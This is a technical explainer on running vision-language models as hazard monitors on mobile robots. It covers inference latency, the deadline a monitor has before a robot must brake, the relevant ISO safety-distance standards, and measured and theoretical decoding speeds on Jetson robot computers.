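# Running vision-language safety monitors on robots: onboard compute, inference delay and loss of the network link

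## What a vision-language monitor does on a robot and why its speed matters

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Robot developers have begun to use VLMs as safety monitors, which are programs that watch a robot and its surroundings. A monitor does not steer the robot, but it can trigger a fallback, which is a safer behaviour such as slowing, stopping or asking a person. A VLM monitor takes a camera image or short clip, along with a written instruction about what counts as dangerous or abnormal, and outputs a verdict on that image or clip, such as "normal" or "anomaly". The verdict is useful only if it arrives before the robot has to start braking. This is hard because large models are slow, the computers that fit on a robot are small, and a model in a distant data centre works only while the robot has a network connection.

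### Hazards that obstacle detection misses

Most mobile robots already detect obstacles and stop for them, but this equipment can miss hazards such as wet cement. In *Context is king*, Nefedov (2026) wants Avride's self-driving delivery robots to avoid situations such as unmapped roadwork on city pavements, where fresh cement can look like ordinary grey pavement. Suppose a robot approaches such a patch at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s². The patch is recognisable in its camera images from 6 m away, but its obstacle sensors may not detect it.

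Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) lists what each sensor on one factory transport robot can detect. The laser scanners detect only objects that cross a horizontal plane 200 mm above the floor. The 3D cameras produce a cloud of depth points but don't recognise what the points belong to, and they miss holes and descending stairs. Infrared sensors at the corners find low objects such as pallets, but only within 5 to 20 cm, which is too close for a robot at full speed to stop. The laser scanners would miss a slab of cement level with the pavement, and the 3D cameras would record it as flat ground.

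Outdoor robots have more capable perception than the MiR250, which is designed for dry floors. Avride's models recognize cyclists, children, wheelchairs and emergency vehicles, according to Nefedov. But a passer-by who sees a barrier, a worker with a trowel and a sheen on the ground would conclude that the concrete is wet, and a list of detected objects does not include that conclusion.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, call such events semantic failure modes. The robot's position and speed stay within their limits, but the context makes the action wrong. Their example is a drone that is able to land on a landing zone covered in burning debris but should not. An engineer could train a detector for burning debris, and another for wet cement, but they argue that there will always be some class of failure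 nobody anticipated. A large general model may recognise a scene nobody prepared it for, because it was trained on so much text and imagery. It must then determine whether the scene is dangerous, since many unusual scenes, such as a brass band on the pavement, are harmless and the robot can drive past them.

Road vehicles provide real cases. Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) describes a Cruise taxi that got stuck after apparently mistaking the concrete for road, and Scientific American's *‘Robo-Taxi Takeover’ Hits Speed Bumps* mentions the same incident. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that Waymo approved a recall of 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 because its driving system could enter these zones at speed, partly because it failed to recognise them. These incidents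 are evidence that the gap exists, but none of them tested a VLM monitor, so they don't show whether one would have closed it.

### The stop function, the policy and the monitor

A robot with a VLM monitor has three layers that can affect its motion, and they run at very different speeds.

The certified stop function keeps the robot from hitting people and objects. Its usual sensor is a safety laser scanner, which sends out pulses of light off a rotating mirror and computes distance from the time each reflection takes to return. On the MiR250, the scanners cover a protective field around the robot that lengthens with speed. At 1.3 to 1.7 m/s, it reaches 2.1 m ahead. Anything inside the field triggers a protective stop, in which a safety controller separate from the robot's main computer cuts power to the motors, and the robot brakes. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks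 requires brakes that can stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, as ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023* explains.

The scanner checks only whether something inside the protective field reflects light. By default it has to detect an object in two successive rotations before it reacts, according to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021). Safety functions built on these scanners can reach performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades in the standard ISO 13849. In a scanner manual, SICK warns that for an object 150 mm across and a speed of 1.6 m/s, protection can fail if the response takes longer than 90 milliseconds.

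The policy is the learned program that chooses the robot's actions. A faster controller usually turns those actions into motor commands. In Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots, the policy produces actions 200 times a second. A later version adds a balance and contact controller that runs 1,000 times a second, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. Wheeled and legged robots that navigate by VLM can have much slower high-level policies. *MemVLN* (2026) describes one that takes a large fraction of a second per decision, while a separate control thread sends roughly 30 commands per second.

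A policy may itself contain a VLM. Helix, for example, has one that updates 7 to 9 times a second and helps choose the robot's movements. Policies that turn images and instructions into actions are called vision-language-action models, and much of what researchers have measured about running large models on robots comes from them.

The monitor is the slowest of the three layers when it relies on a large model. Avride's robots, for instance, send it one snapshot every few seconds. The scanner, not the monitor, stops the robot for a pedestrian who steps out 2 m ahead. The monitor is for hazards further away, such as the cement when it is still 6 m ahead and nothing has entered the protective field.

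A monitor does not have to be a VLM. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a policy's internal signals to estimate how far a task has advanced, and flags departures from the expected progress. This is far faster than querying an external model, but it tracks progress rather than hazards, so it would not flag a robot driving smoothly towards wet cement until the wheels sank.

### From camera to fallback

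Latency is the time from capturing an image to getting the monitor's verdict on it. The image passes through several steps, and each adds delay.

The camera first records the image, then the robot's main processor resizes it, combines it with the written instruction and copies the result to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. If the model runs elsewhere, the robot must also compress the image and send it. Published timings often leave out part of this process. For example, *MemVLN* starts timing when the image is already in memory, so its timings exclude the camera's delay.

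In the next step, image encoding, the VLM's vision encoder converts the picture into a series of tokens, the units of a model's input and output. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. The model processes the image tokens together with the words of the instruction.

Inference, the running of the trained model, then has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. The GPU can process the tokens in parallel, so a long instruction takes less time than its length suggests. In decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each token requires another pass through the network, and on every pass the processor has to fetch nearly all of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) from memory. It does very little arithmetic with each weight before it needs the next, so memory speed limits decoding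 speed, as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) notes.

This is why a large model that writes an explanation is slow. If every pass takes the same time, a 100-token explanation takes about 100 times as long to decode as a one-token verdict. Even short outputs can be slow to decode. When *ASENA* (2026) ran a navigation model on a humanoid's own computer, decoding 32 tokens took several times as long as image encoding and prefill together.

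Asking the model for the verdict alone shortens the delay but may make the verdict less accurate. Sinha and colleagues note that language models typically need to generate a long sequence of text to reason their way to the correct decision. An engineer can have the model put the verdict first and the explanation after it, so that the robot can act on the first word. This doesn't remove the trade-off, because the explanation then comes too late to improve the verdict and serves only as a record for whoever reviews the event.

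After decoding, an ordinary program parses the text, meaning it extracts a value the robot's software can use. Sinha and colleagues reduce the answer to a number, where 0 lets the robot carry on and each other number selects one prepared intervention, such as landing in a particular field. They prompt the model to follow a strict template, which makes parsing reliable and keeps the answer's length consistent, so they can put an upper limit on the waiting time. If an answer breaks the template, the parser can't extract a value from it, even if the content is sensible.

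In the last step, the software matches the verdict to a fallback and carries it out. On the MiR250, external equipment can request a protective stop or a reduced speed of 0.3 m/s through dedicated electrical inputs, and an integrator could in principle let a monitor use them. The certificate would then cover the braking but not the judgment that triggered it. If the fallback is a call to a person, as at Avride, the time that person needs to look at the scene and respond adds to the latency.

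### Where the model can run

An onboard model runs on the robot. An edge model runs on a server near the robot, for example in the same warehouse, and a cloud model runs in a distant data centre. But when Nefedov writes of moving models "to the edge", he means the robot's own computer, and papers on robot hardware often use "edge" this way too.

Remote servers can run larger models on faster processors, but the monitor then depends on a network that may be slow or absent. Onboard, the first limit is memory capacity, because the model's weights have to fit. Robot computers such as NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor have one memory for the main processor and the GPU, so the monitor shares that memory with the policy, the maps and the camera software.

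Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can fetch data from memory, can also limit the monitor's speed. According to the specifications in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, the Thor's low-power memory has roughly a quarter of the bandwidth of a high-end desktop graphics card and a thirtieth of that of a current data-centre GPU. The paper concludes that bandwidth limits even image encoding and prefill on the Thor, whereas arithmetic is the limit for these steps on most GPUs. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), however, finds that bandwidth limits a short prefill on a Jetson but inefficient software limits a long one, and that the main processor can delay image preparation. A faster GPU alone would not fix any of these bottlenecks.

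Power use matters because the computer and the motors usually share a battery. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) lists a rated power of 130 watts for the Thor, compared with 575 watts for the desktop card used in its experiments. Lowering clock speeds does not always save energy. In *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), slowing the memory increased the energy used per inference on both robot computers tested.

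Nearly all the electrical power a computer draws becomes heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down. *LoopQ* (2026) measured Thor with the fan at maximum and found no such slowdown. A sealed robot in the summer sun may overheat, and its monitor would then run slower than it did in testing.

If the monitor runs on the same processor as the policy, the two compete for memory bandwidth and computing time, and each can delay the other. A delayed policy acts on older images, so a monitor added for safety can make the driving worse.

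Two techniques make a model easier to fit on a robot's onboard computer. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Both reduce the computation needed for each pass through the network, but Sinha and colleagues point out that the model must still generate a long chain of reasoning token by token.

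### Verdicts that come late or never come

A monitor that judges every image correctly can still fail because of timing. In the first case, its verdict comes too late. The robot keeps moving while the model works, and past a certain point it can no longer brake before reaching the cement. A correct "anomaly" verdict after that point can't prevent the accident. The delay can come from slow decoding or from a long interval between snapshots, since a hazard that appears just after one image has to wait for the next. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trade-off between safety and latency, in which the time spent on diagnosis can cause the collision that the diagnosis should have prevented.

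In the second case, no verdict arrives because the network drops, the model's process crashes, or the parser rejects the answer. The robot's response then depends on how its software handles a missing verdict. The stop input on the MiR250 requires a constant 24-volt signal on two pins before the robot may drive, so a cut wire stops it. But if a monitor sends a message only when it finds a hazard, the robot keeps driving when the connection fails, because a dead connection and an empty pavement both produce no message.

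## How much time the monitor has

A monitor's deadline is the longest it can take to issue a stop command after a hazard becomes visible and still have the robot stop in time. The deadline depends on the robot's speed, how hard it can brake and the distance at which the monitor can recognise the hazard. An engineer with these figures can calculate the deadline before testing any model, and rule out models that are too slow.

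### From speed to a deadline

The robot keeps moving at speed v during four delays, which add up. The sampling interval is the time between one image the monitor examines and the next. The monitor's latency is the time it takes to return a verdict on an image. Some systems act only after two or more alarms in a row, and the confirmation time is the wait for the alarms after the first. The actuation delay is the time between the stop command and the brakes taking hold.

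The robot then slows at a constant deceleration a, which takes a distance of v²/(2a). The engineer adds a margin, which is the gap that should remain between the stopped robot and the hazard. The total is:

Distance needed = v × (sampling interval + latency + confirmation time + actuation delay) + v²/(2a) + margin

The robot stops in time if this is no more than D, the distance at which the monitor can recognise the hazard. Writing m for the margin and rearranging gives the deadline:

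Deadline = (D − m)/v − v/(2a) − actuation delay

The sampling interval, latency and confirmation time together have to fit within it.

The formula includes the whole sampling interval because it describes the worst case, in which a hazard comes into view just after the camera takes an image and isn't captured until the next one. The average wait for the next image is half an interval, but the wait is longer than that for about half of all hazards. If a monitor takes a new image only when it has finished processing the last one, its sampling interval equals its latency, so its worst case is twice its latency.

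### The example robot

The delivery robot can recognise the wet cement from 6 m away. Travelling at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1.5 m/s², it needs 0.75 m to stop. With a margin of 0.5 m, 4.75 m remain, which the robot covers in about 3.17 s. If the brakes take 0.1 s to respond, the monitor has about 3.07 s to call for a stop.

| Monitor | Worst-case time to the stop command | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Stops within 6 m? |
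|---|---|---|---|
| 2 verdicts a second, 0.5 s latency, acts on one alarm | 1.0 s | 2.90 m | Yes |
| 2 verdicts a second, 0.5 s latency, acts on two successive alarms | 1.5 s | 3.65 m | Yes |
| One snapshot every 5 s, 1.7 s latency, acts on one alarm | 6.7 s | 11.45 m | No |

The monitor that gives two verdicts a second has time to spare, and the engineer can use some of it to require a second alarm before stopping the robot, which reduces needless stops. The monitor that takes a snapshot every 5 s gives its verdict in time only if the cement comes into view no more than 1.37 s before a snapshot. This happens by chance in about 27% of approaches, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence that the monitor is fast enough.

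The robot could still use this slow monitor if it drove more slowly. To find the highest safe speed, set the distance needed equal to D and solve for v. Writing T for the sum of the four delays, which is 6.8 s here, the condition is a quadratic equation:

v²/(2a) + vT + m = D

v²/3 + 6.8v − 5.5 = 0

Its positive solution is:

v = −aT + √(a²T² + 2a(D − m)) = −10.2 + √(104.04 + 16.5) ≈ 0.78 m/s

This is about half the original speed. Better brakes would hardly help, because the robot needs only 0.2 m to brake but travels 5.3 m while waiting for the monitor's result. Taking one snapshot a second, with the same 1.7 s latency, would cut the worst-case delay to 2.7 s. That is short enough for the robot to run at full speed, but the model would have to process five times as many images.

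Higher speeds shorten the deadline quickly, because the robot covers the distance sooner and also needs more of it to brake. At 3 m/s the deadline would be 0.73 s, and even the monitor that gives two verdicts a second would miss it. If the robot can speed up while the monitor is working, the engineer should calculate the deadline from the highest speed it could reach.

### How far ahead the monitor can recognise a hazard

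The recognition distance is harder to establish than the speed or braking performance. For a collision-avoidance system on small aircraft, *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) derives it from the size of the object in the image. The vision system needs another aircraft to cover at least 14 pixels for a 95% probability of tracking it. With the system's cameras, this gives a maximum distance of about 163 times the other aircraft's frontal diagonal, or 287 m for one test aircraft and 525 m for a larger one. In a head-on encounter, these distances leave 14.35 s and 13.12 s. The larger aircraft leaves less time because the closing speed is about twice as high.

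The same approach works on a pavement. The robot's software usually shrinks the image before the VLM processes it, so cement that is clear in the camera image at 6 m may cover too few pixels in the model's input. The engineer should measure the detection distance at the image size the monitor will use, and state the recall (the share of real hazards the monitor flags) at that distance, because recall normally falls with distance.

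A monitor that misses a hazard in one image may catch it in the next, but this takes more time. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024) presents a small network that estimates motion in camera images on tiny drones. Its speed analysis includes the time for as many inferences as a method needs to reach a required detection rate. With a sensing range of 3.5 m, the theoretical maximum speed is about 16 m/s with EdgeFlowNet and about 9 m/s with a slower method. EdgeFlowNet allows the higher speed, although it detects only 70% of obstacles per inference, because it can run the next inference so soon.

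The argument for relying on repeated looks is weaker for a VLM. Repeated looks help most when the misses are independent, but a VLM that mistakes wet cement for dry pavement may well make the same mistake half a second later, when the view has barely changed.

### Earlier limits for drones and cars

*How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2019) derived limits of this kind for drones before anyone ran a VLM on a robot. It relates the longest tolerable perception latency to the robot's desired speed, sensing range and maximum acceleration. The robot in the paper keeps its forward speed and dodges sideways around static obstacles. The time a dodge takes depends on how far the robot has to move sideways and how hard it can accelerate, whereas braking takes longer the faster the robot is going. A monitor that can only trigger a stop therefore runs out of time sooner at high speed.

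They applied the analysis to quadrotors and compared ordinary cameras with event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole frames. IEEE Spectrum found it a little surprising that event cameras did not offer a bigger latency benefit at lower speeds. Saving a few milliseconds makes little difference when a robot has seconds to react. Bonazzi, Vogt and colleagues (2025) report an end-to-end latency of about 2.14 ms for a drone system in *Towards Low-Latency Event-based Obstacle Avoidance on a FPGA-Drone*. The example robot would move 3 mm in that time, and 0.75 m during a half-second VLM inference.

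Later work adds delays and movements that the 2019 analysis left out. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) includes the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can move sideways. The quadrotor's speed limit depends on the frame interval and the processing time, as the deadline formula does. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) adds the time the tracking software takes to decide, and lets both the drone and the obstacle move. It also requires the drone to stay safe throughout the encounter, not only when the two paths cross.

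*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) calculates the lowest rate at which a car can safely process camera frames. For each nearby road user, it starts with a long latency, such as 1 s, and checks whether the car could still avoid a collision by braking hard. If not, it reduces the latency in steps of 33 ms until the car could. Each camera's frame rate is then one divided by the shortest tolerable latency among the road users in its view.

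Zhuyi calculates the added confirmation delay by multiplying the difference between the candidate latency and the system's current latency by the number of frames the system takes to confirm an object. The experiments use five frames, so raising the latency from 33 ms to 133 ms adds 0.5 s of confirmation delay on top of 0.1 s of processing. The calculation also includes safety margins, such as counting only 90% of the available distance.

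In nine simulated driving scenarios, the car needed to process at most 36% of the frames that a system running at 30 frames a second would process. This result covers only those scenarios and ordinary object detection, where the software tracks positions and speeds. The method is still useful for a VLM monitor because it recalculates the deadline as the scene changes. A robot could take fewer snapshots while it moves slowly through a crowd, or limit its speed when its monitor slows down. Hsiao and colleagues also propose continually comparing the actual processing rate with the required one. If the rate is too low, the car can activate a backup system, switch off non-essential tasks or raise the rate. A similar comparison can show when the latest verdict from a robot's monitor has expired.

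### Safety-distance standards

Machine builders have long used a related formula to decide how far a safeguard must be from a dangerous machine. It appears in ISO 13855, whose current, third edition ISO (2024) published in November 2024 to replace the 2010 edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance, the minimum distance between the hazard and the point where the safeguard reacts. K is the approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. T is the overall response time, from the sensor's reaction until the machine is safe, including the time the machine takes to stop. DDS allows for how far a body part can reach past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. Z covers other effects, such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

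The 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines and people approaching from an unknown direction. It includes another term, SM, for the distance the machine itself travels:

S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

If a robot holds its speed until it brakes, SM is its speed multiplied by the delay before braking, plus v²/(2a), which matches the movement terms of the deadline formula. The main difference is K × T, which accounts for a person walking while the robot reacts and brakes. The deadline formula doesn't need this term for cement, because cement doesn't move.

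This term matters a great deal for a slow monitor. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the example robot relied on the monitor with two verdicts a second to stop for a person walking towards it. T would be 2.1 s: 1.0 s for the verdict, 0.1 s for actuation and 1.0 s for braking. In that time the person would cover 3.36 m and the robot 2.4 m, a total of 5.76 m before adding DDS and Z. Requiring two successive alarms would raise the total to 7.31 m. The robot would then fail to stop in time for a pedestrian recognised 6 m away, although it stops comfortably for cement at that distance.

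Factories also use a function called speed and separation monitoring. The control system tracks how far away people are and slows or stops the robot to keep the gap large enough. The requirements are in ISO 10218-2. ISO (2025) published the second edition in February 2025. This edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share their workspace with people, and has a mandatory annex on the separation distance.

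A VLM verdict does not replace the robot's safety functions, even if it meets the deadline. ISO 13855 defines a safeguard's response time as a maximum, and its detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone. A VLM's response time varies from one image to the next, and no test piece represents every dangerous scene. The standard covers some camera-based devices, but these use stereo vision or known reference patterns and have their own technical specifications.

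Reliability is another obstacle. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the new ISO 10218-2 bases the required performance level of each safety function on the risk, whereas the previous edition often required level d for everything. To count a VLM as a safety function, a developer would have to show that the whole chain from camera to stop command reaches the required level, which high accuracy on test images does not establish.

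ISO 10218-2 applies to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 and over and does not account for running, jumping or falling, so its approach speeds do not describe a child running across a pavement. The standards' method of calculation is sound for a delivery robot, but the developer has to justify different values. In both industrial and public settings, a VLM monitor can request an extra stop or a lower speed, but a "normal" verdict should never cancel a stop or shorten the scanner's protective field.

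### How quickly hazards develop

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) consider half-second inference acceptable for a driving monitor that runs once or twice a second, arguing that semantic anomalies (hazards that depend on context) "evolve over seconds, not milliseconds". They cite no source or measurement for this.

A monitor that samples the scene once a second can track hazards that develop over several seconds, such as a liquid spreading across a warehouse floor or a crowd gathering around an accident. Wet cement hardly changes while the robot approaches, so the robot's speed sets the deadline. That deadline can be short for a fast vehicle. A car at 30 m/s covers 45 m during a one-second sampling interval and a half-second inference, before it begins to brake.

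Other hazards are sudden, such as a box falling off a trolley. If the box lands 1 m ahead of the example robot, no monitor could preserve the 0.5 m margin, because braking alone takes 0.75 m. The robot has to rely on its scanner to stop before contact.

A hazard can also exist for hours before it suddenly comes into view. In one of Zhuyi's scenarios, the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. A parked van might similarly hide the cement until the robot is 3 m away, which would cut the deadline from 3.07 s to 1.07 s. The monitor with two verdicts a second would just meet that deadline if one alarm were enough, but not if two were required. An engineer should therefore list how fast each hazard changes and the shortest distance at which it can first come into view.

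There is little direct evidence that semantic anomalies unfold slowly. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) tested whether a VLM judged 72 driving clips better when it received more frames per second. Accuracy fell from 63.9% at 4 frames a second to 61.1% at 8, a difference of two clips. Enlarging the images at 8 frames a second raised it to 73.6%. These results suggest that the model gained nothing from more frequent frames, which is consistent with slow anomalies. But the test didn't measure how early warnings came, and both frame rates were well above the one or two verdicts a second that Runwal and colleagues propose.

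### Early warnings in recordings of three robots

In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) measured warning times directly, using 25 recordings with 34,912 frames from three case studies: a robot moving among people indoors, PAL Robotics' TIAGo robot driving indoors, and a robot in outdoor crowds. They labelled each frame "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe", mainly by the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. The threshold for "unsafe" was 0.35 m for TIAGo, 0.5 m in the outdoor crowds and 0.6 m for the other indoor robot, where bumper contact also counted as unsafe.

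Three general-purpose VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) then classified the frames without training on the task. Each model received between 2 and 32 recent images. In half the configurations, it also received laser scanner readings and odometry (the robot's record of its own motion).

For the timing analysis, "potentially unsafe" counted as a warning. Farooq and colleagues calculated the lead time from the warning to the start of the unsafe event, and compared it with the time the robot would need:

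Required lead time = reaction time + braking time + margin

A warning with less than this lead time was too late. One that exceeded it by more than a set allowance, which they varied from 1 to 5 s, was too early. Anything in between was actionable. They tested 24 configurations of Qwen and InternVL on 86 unsafe events. These are the results for three of them with the 5 s allowance:

| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
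|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images with laser and odometry | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

Of the 24 configurations, the two-image InternVL one had the most actionable warnings, at 22% of events. With a 1 s allowance it had only 9. Longer image histories did not reliably help, so a robot with little memory may not be at a disadvantage.

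A warning that is "too early" still leaves time to stop. With these warnings included, the two-image configuration gave enough notice for 68 of the 86 events (79%). This figure may be too generous, because a model that warns very often will warn before most events by chance. The timing analysis starts from the unsafe events, so it leaves out warnings that were not followed by one. An engineer would need to count these warnings to know how often the robot would stop unnecessarily.

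The six-image InternVL configuration missed only two events, but it classified just 54% of frames correctly. Labelling every frame "safe" would have been right for 72%, and the best Qwen configuration reached 73%. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the "unsafe" frames. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur and blocked views may make near-contact harder to recognise, and argue that a warning beforehand is more useful anyway. Their argument is reasonable for a monitor that works alongside a scanner, but failing to recognise unsafe frames would be a serious defect in a monitor that had to stop the robot for a person half a metre away.

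The labels also limit what the study can show about semantic anomalies. They are based on distance and contact, which a laser scanner or bumper can measure without a VLM. A robot heading for wet cement in an empty street would have counted as "safe".

The required lead time is somewhat longer than necessary for stationary obstacles because it includes the full braking time v/a, which is 1 s for the example robot. A braking robot covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed, so braking uses up only 0.5 s of the lead time. Some warnings in the "too late" column might therefore have been early enough. For a person walking towards the robot, the longer lead time is closer to what the robot needs.

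Because the models ran on recordings, their warnings could not change what the robot did. A live robot that slowed down at the first warning would meet people at different times and distances. This might prevent some events or cause new ones, for example if the robot stopped in someone's path. The paper also does not report inference times or the value of the assumed reaction time. If a model's latency on a robot were longer than that reaction time, some of the actionable warnings would have come too late.

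## Measuring and predicting inference time on robot hardware

The example robot's monitor has about 3.07 s to call for a stop after the wet cement comes into view. An engineer can estimate from a data sheet which models are too slow to meet that deadline, then time the rest on the robot. The estimate takes a few minutes, but it can only rule models out, because it gives the shortest inference time the hardware allows and real systems take longer.

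### The limit on decoding speed

Because the processor fetches nearly all of the language model's weights for every token, the decoding rate cannot exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of those weights:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (parameters × bytes per parameter)

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s for the 64 GB Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, so the model can generate at most 14.6 tokens a second at 16 bits and 58.5 at 4 bits. The table repeats the calculation for the newer AGX Thor and the much smaller Orin Nano Super.

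| Computer | Memory bandwidth | 7B model at 16 bits | 100 tokens | 7B model at 4 bits | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 14.6 tokens/s | 6.8 s | 58.5 tokens/s | 1.7 s |
| Jetson AGX Thor, 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 19.5 tokens/s | 5.1 s | 78 tokens/s | 1.3 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super, 8 GB | 102 GB/s | Does not fit | – | 29.1 tokens/s | 3.4 s |

Thor's advertised arithmetic speed is many times that of the AGX Orin, but it can decode only a third faster. A cheaper module in the same product line can decode just as fast. NVIDIA's *Edge Computing* lists a T4000 module with half the memory of Thor's T5000 module and the same memory bandwidth, 273 GB/s, so the two have the same limit on decoding speed for any model that fits on both.

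Shortening the answer can save more time than quantizing the model. On the AGX Orin, decoding a 100-token explanation takes at least 6.8 s at 16 bits and 1.7 s at 4 bits. Decoding a one-token verdict takes 0.07 s at 16 bits, and a five-token verdict takes 0.34 s.

The formula assumes that the model handles one request at a time and produces one token per pass. The second assumption does not hold with speculative decoding, which NVIDIA supports on Thor. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. This can speed up an explanation, but it helps little with a one-word verdict because there is almost nothing to draft.

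### How close real models get

*EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) timed three text-only language models on an AGX Orin in its fastest power mode. The 8-billion-parameter model took 0.09 to 0.10 s to generate each token at 16 bits, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.078 s. Lengthening the prompt from 1 token to about 4,000 increased the time per generated token by only 3.1%.

Small quantized models fall much further short of the limit. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, ran the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Thor. At 16 bits it generated 29.1 tokens a second, about 64% of the limit for 3 billion parameters. At 4 bits it generated 66.3, only 36% of the 4-bit limit. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, measured 24.9 tokens a second for Qwen2-VL-2B at 4 bits on an Orin Nano Super. This is 18% of the limit of 136 tokens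 a second, which is based on the 1.5 billion parameters in the part of the model that generates text.

Part of this gap arises because a 4-bit model file also holds scaling factors and usually keeps some weights at higher precision. Dividing the bandwidth by the size of the language model's file therefore gives a more realistic limit. The rest of the gap probably comes from work that doesn't shrink with the weights, such as unpacking the 4-bit values and starting each operation on the GPU. Based on these few measurements, an engineer might allow 1.3 times the theoretical minimum time for a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters, and three to six times the minimum for a small 4-bit model.

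The same limit also helps to check other people's figures quickly. If someone claims 100 tokens a second for a 16-bit, 8-billion-parameter model on an AGX Orin, the memory would have to supply 1,600 GB/s, about eight times what it can. The figure must come from another computer, a smaller model file or several requests run at once.

### Prefill and image encoding

In prefill, the processor fetches the weights once for the whole prompt. Each weight then takes part in about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every input token. Prefill can therefore run up against either the arithmetic throughput or the memory bandwidth. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* estimates both times for each block of the model, takes the longer one and adds up the blocks:

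Minimum time = sum over blocks of max(operations / throughput, bytes / bandwidth)

If the 7-billion-parameter model is treated as a single block at 16 bits, it needs 14 trillion operations to process a 1,000-token prompt. The paper puts Thor's throughput at 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 56 ms, while fetching the weights takes 51 ms. The two times are equal at about 900 tokens. For shorter prompts, the time to fetch the weights sets the minimum inference time.

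To predict inference time, the engineer has to use the throughput for the precision the model runs at. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations per second for Thor, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and sparse models, in which the hardware skips some of the weights. The 8-bit figure without sparsity is 517 trillion, and the 16-bit figure is about an eighth of the advertised one.

Kubwimana and Huang fitted a formula to their prefill measurements on the AGX Orin instead. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the time in seconds is:

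Prefill time = 6.65 × 10⁻⁷ n² + 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ n + 0.104

Here n is the number of input tokens, rounded up to a multiple of 128 because the GPU works on blocks of fixed size. The formula gives 0.43 s for 512 tokens and 1.10 s for 1,024. One token more than 512 raises n to 640 and adds about 0.14 s, so trimming a few words from the instruction may save a whole 128-token step or nothing. On 50 questions not used for the fit, the prefill formula was off by 13% on average for this model. The prediction for prefill and decoding together was off by less than 1%, because decoding took nearly all the time.

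They conclude that only models of about 1.5 billion parameters can respond within a second on such hardware. They reach this conclusion because the models in their tests wrote long answers. By their formulas, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 256 tokens and writes one would take about 0.32 s.

That figure is for text alone. A VLM also has to encode the image, which can make the estimate far too low. Duan and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B an image and a short question on Thor, 281 input tokens in total. At Thor's 16-bit throughput, the language model's arithmetic would take about 9 ms, but they measured a prefill time of 1.54 s. The same model processed an 11-token text prompt in 0.12 s, so most of the extra time was spent on the image. InternVL3-8B has twice as many parameters and processed 941 tokens, but it finished sooner, in roughly 1.0 to 1.2 s, estimated by dividing its reported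 energy by the range of power the models drew.

Duan and colleagues measured prefill speeds from 182 to 2,909 tokens a second across the models they tested on Thor, and they attribute most of this spread to the vision encoder and the software that runs it. Parameter count and token count are both poor guides to how long a VLM takes to read an image, so an engineer has to measure it.

The inference engine, the program that loads and runs the model, also matters. Duan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 4 bits with the engine llama.cpp and at 16 bits with vLLM. The 4-bit version used half as much energy per output token, but three times as much to read the image. From their figures, the 16-bit version uses less total energy for answers of up to about 16 tokens. The board drew similar power in most of their tests, so the 16-bit version should also finish a one-word verdict sooner. They compared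 the engines on only one model and changed the precision at the same time, so their results are a reason to time both engines but don't establish which to choose.

### Published measurements on robot computers

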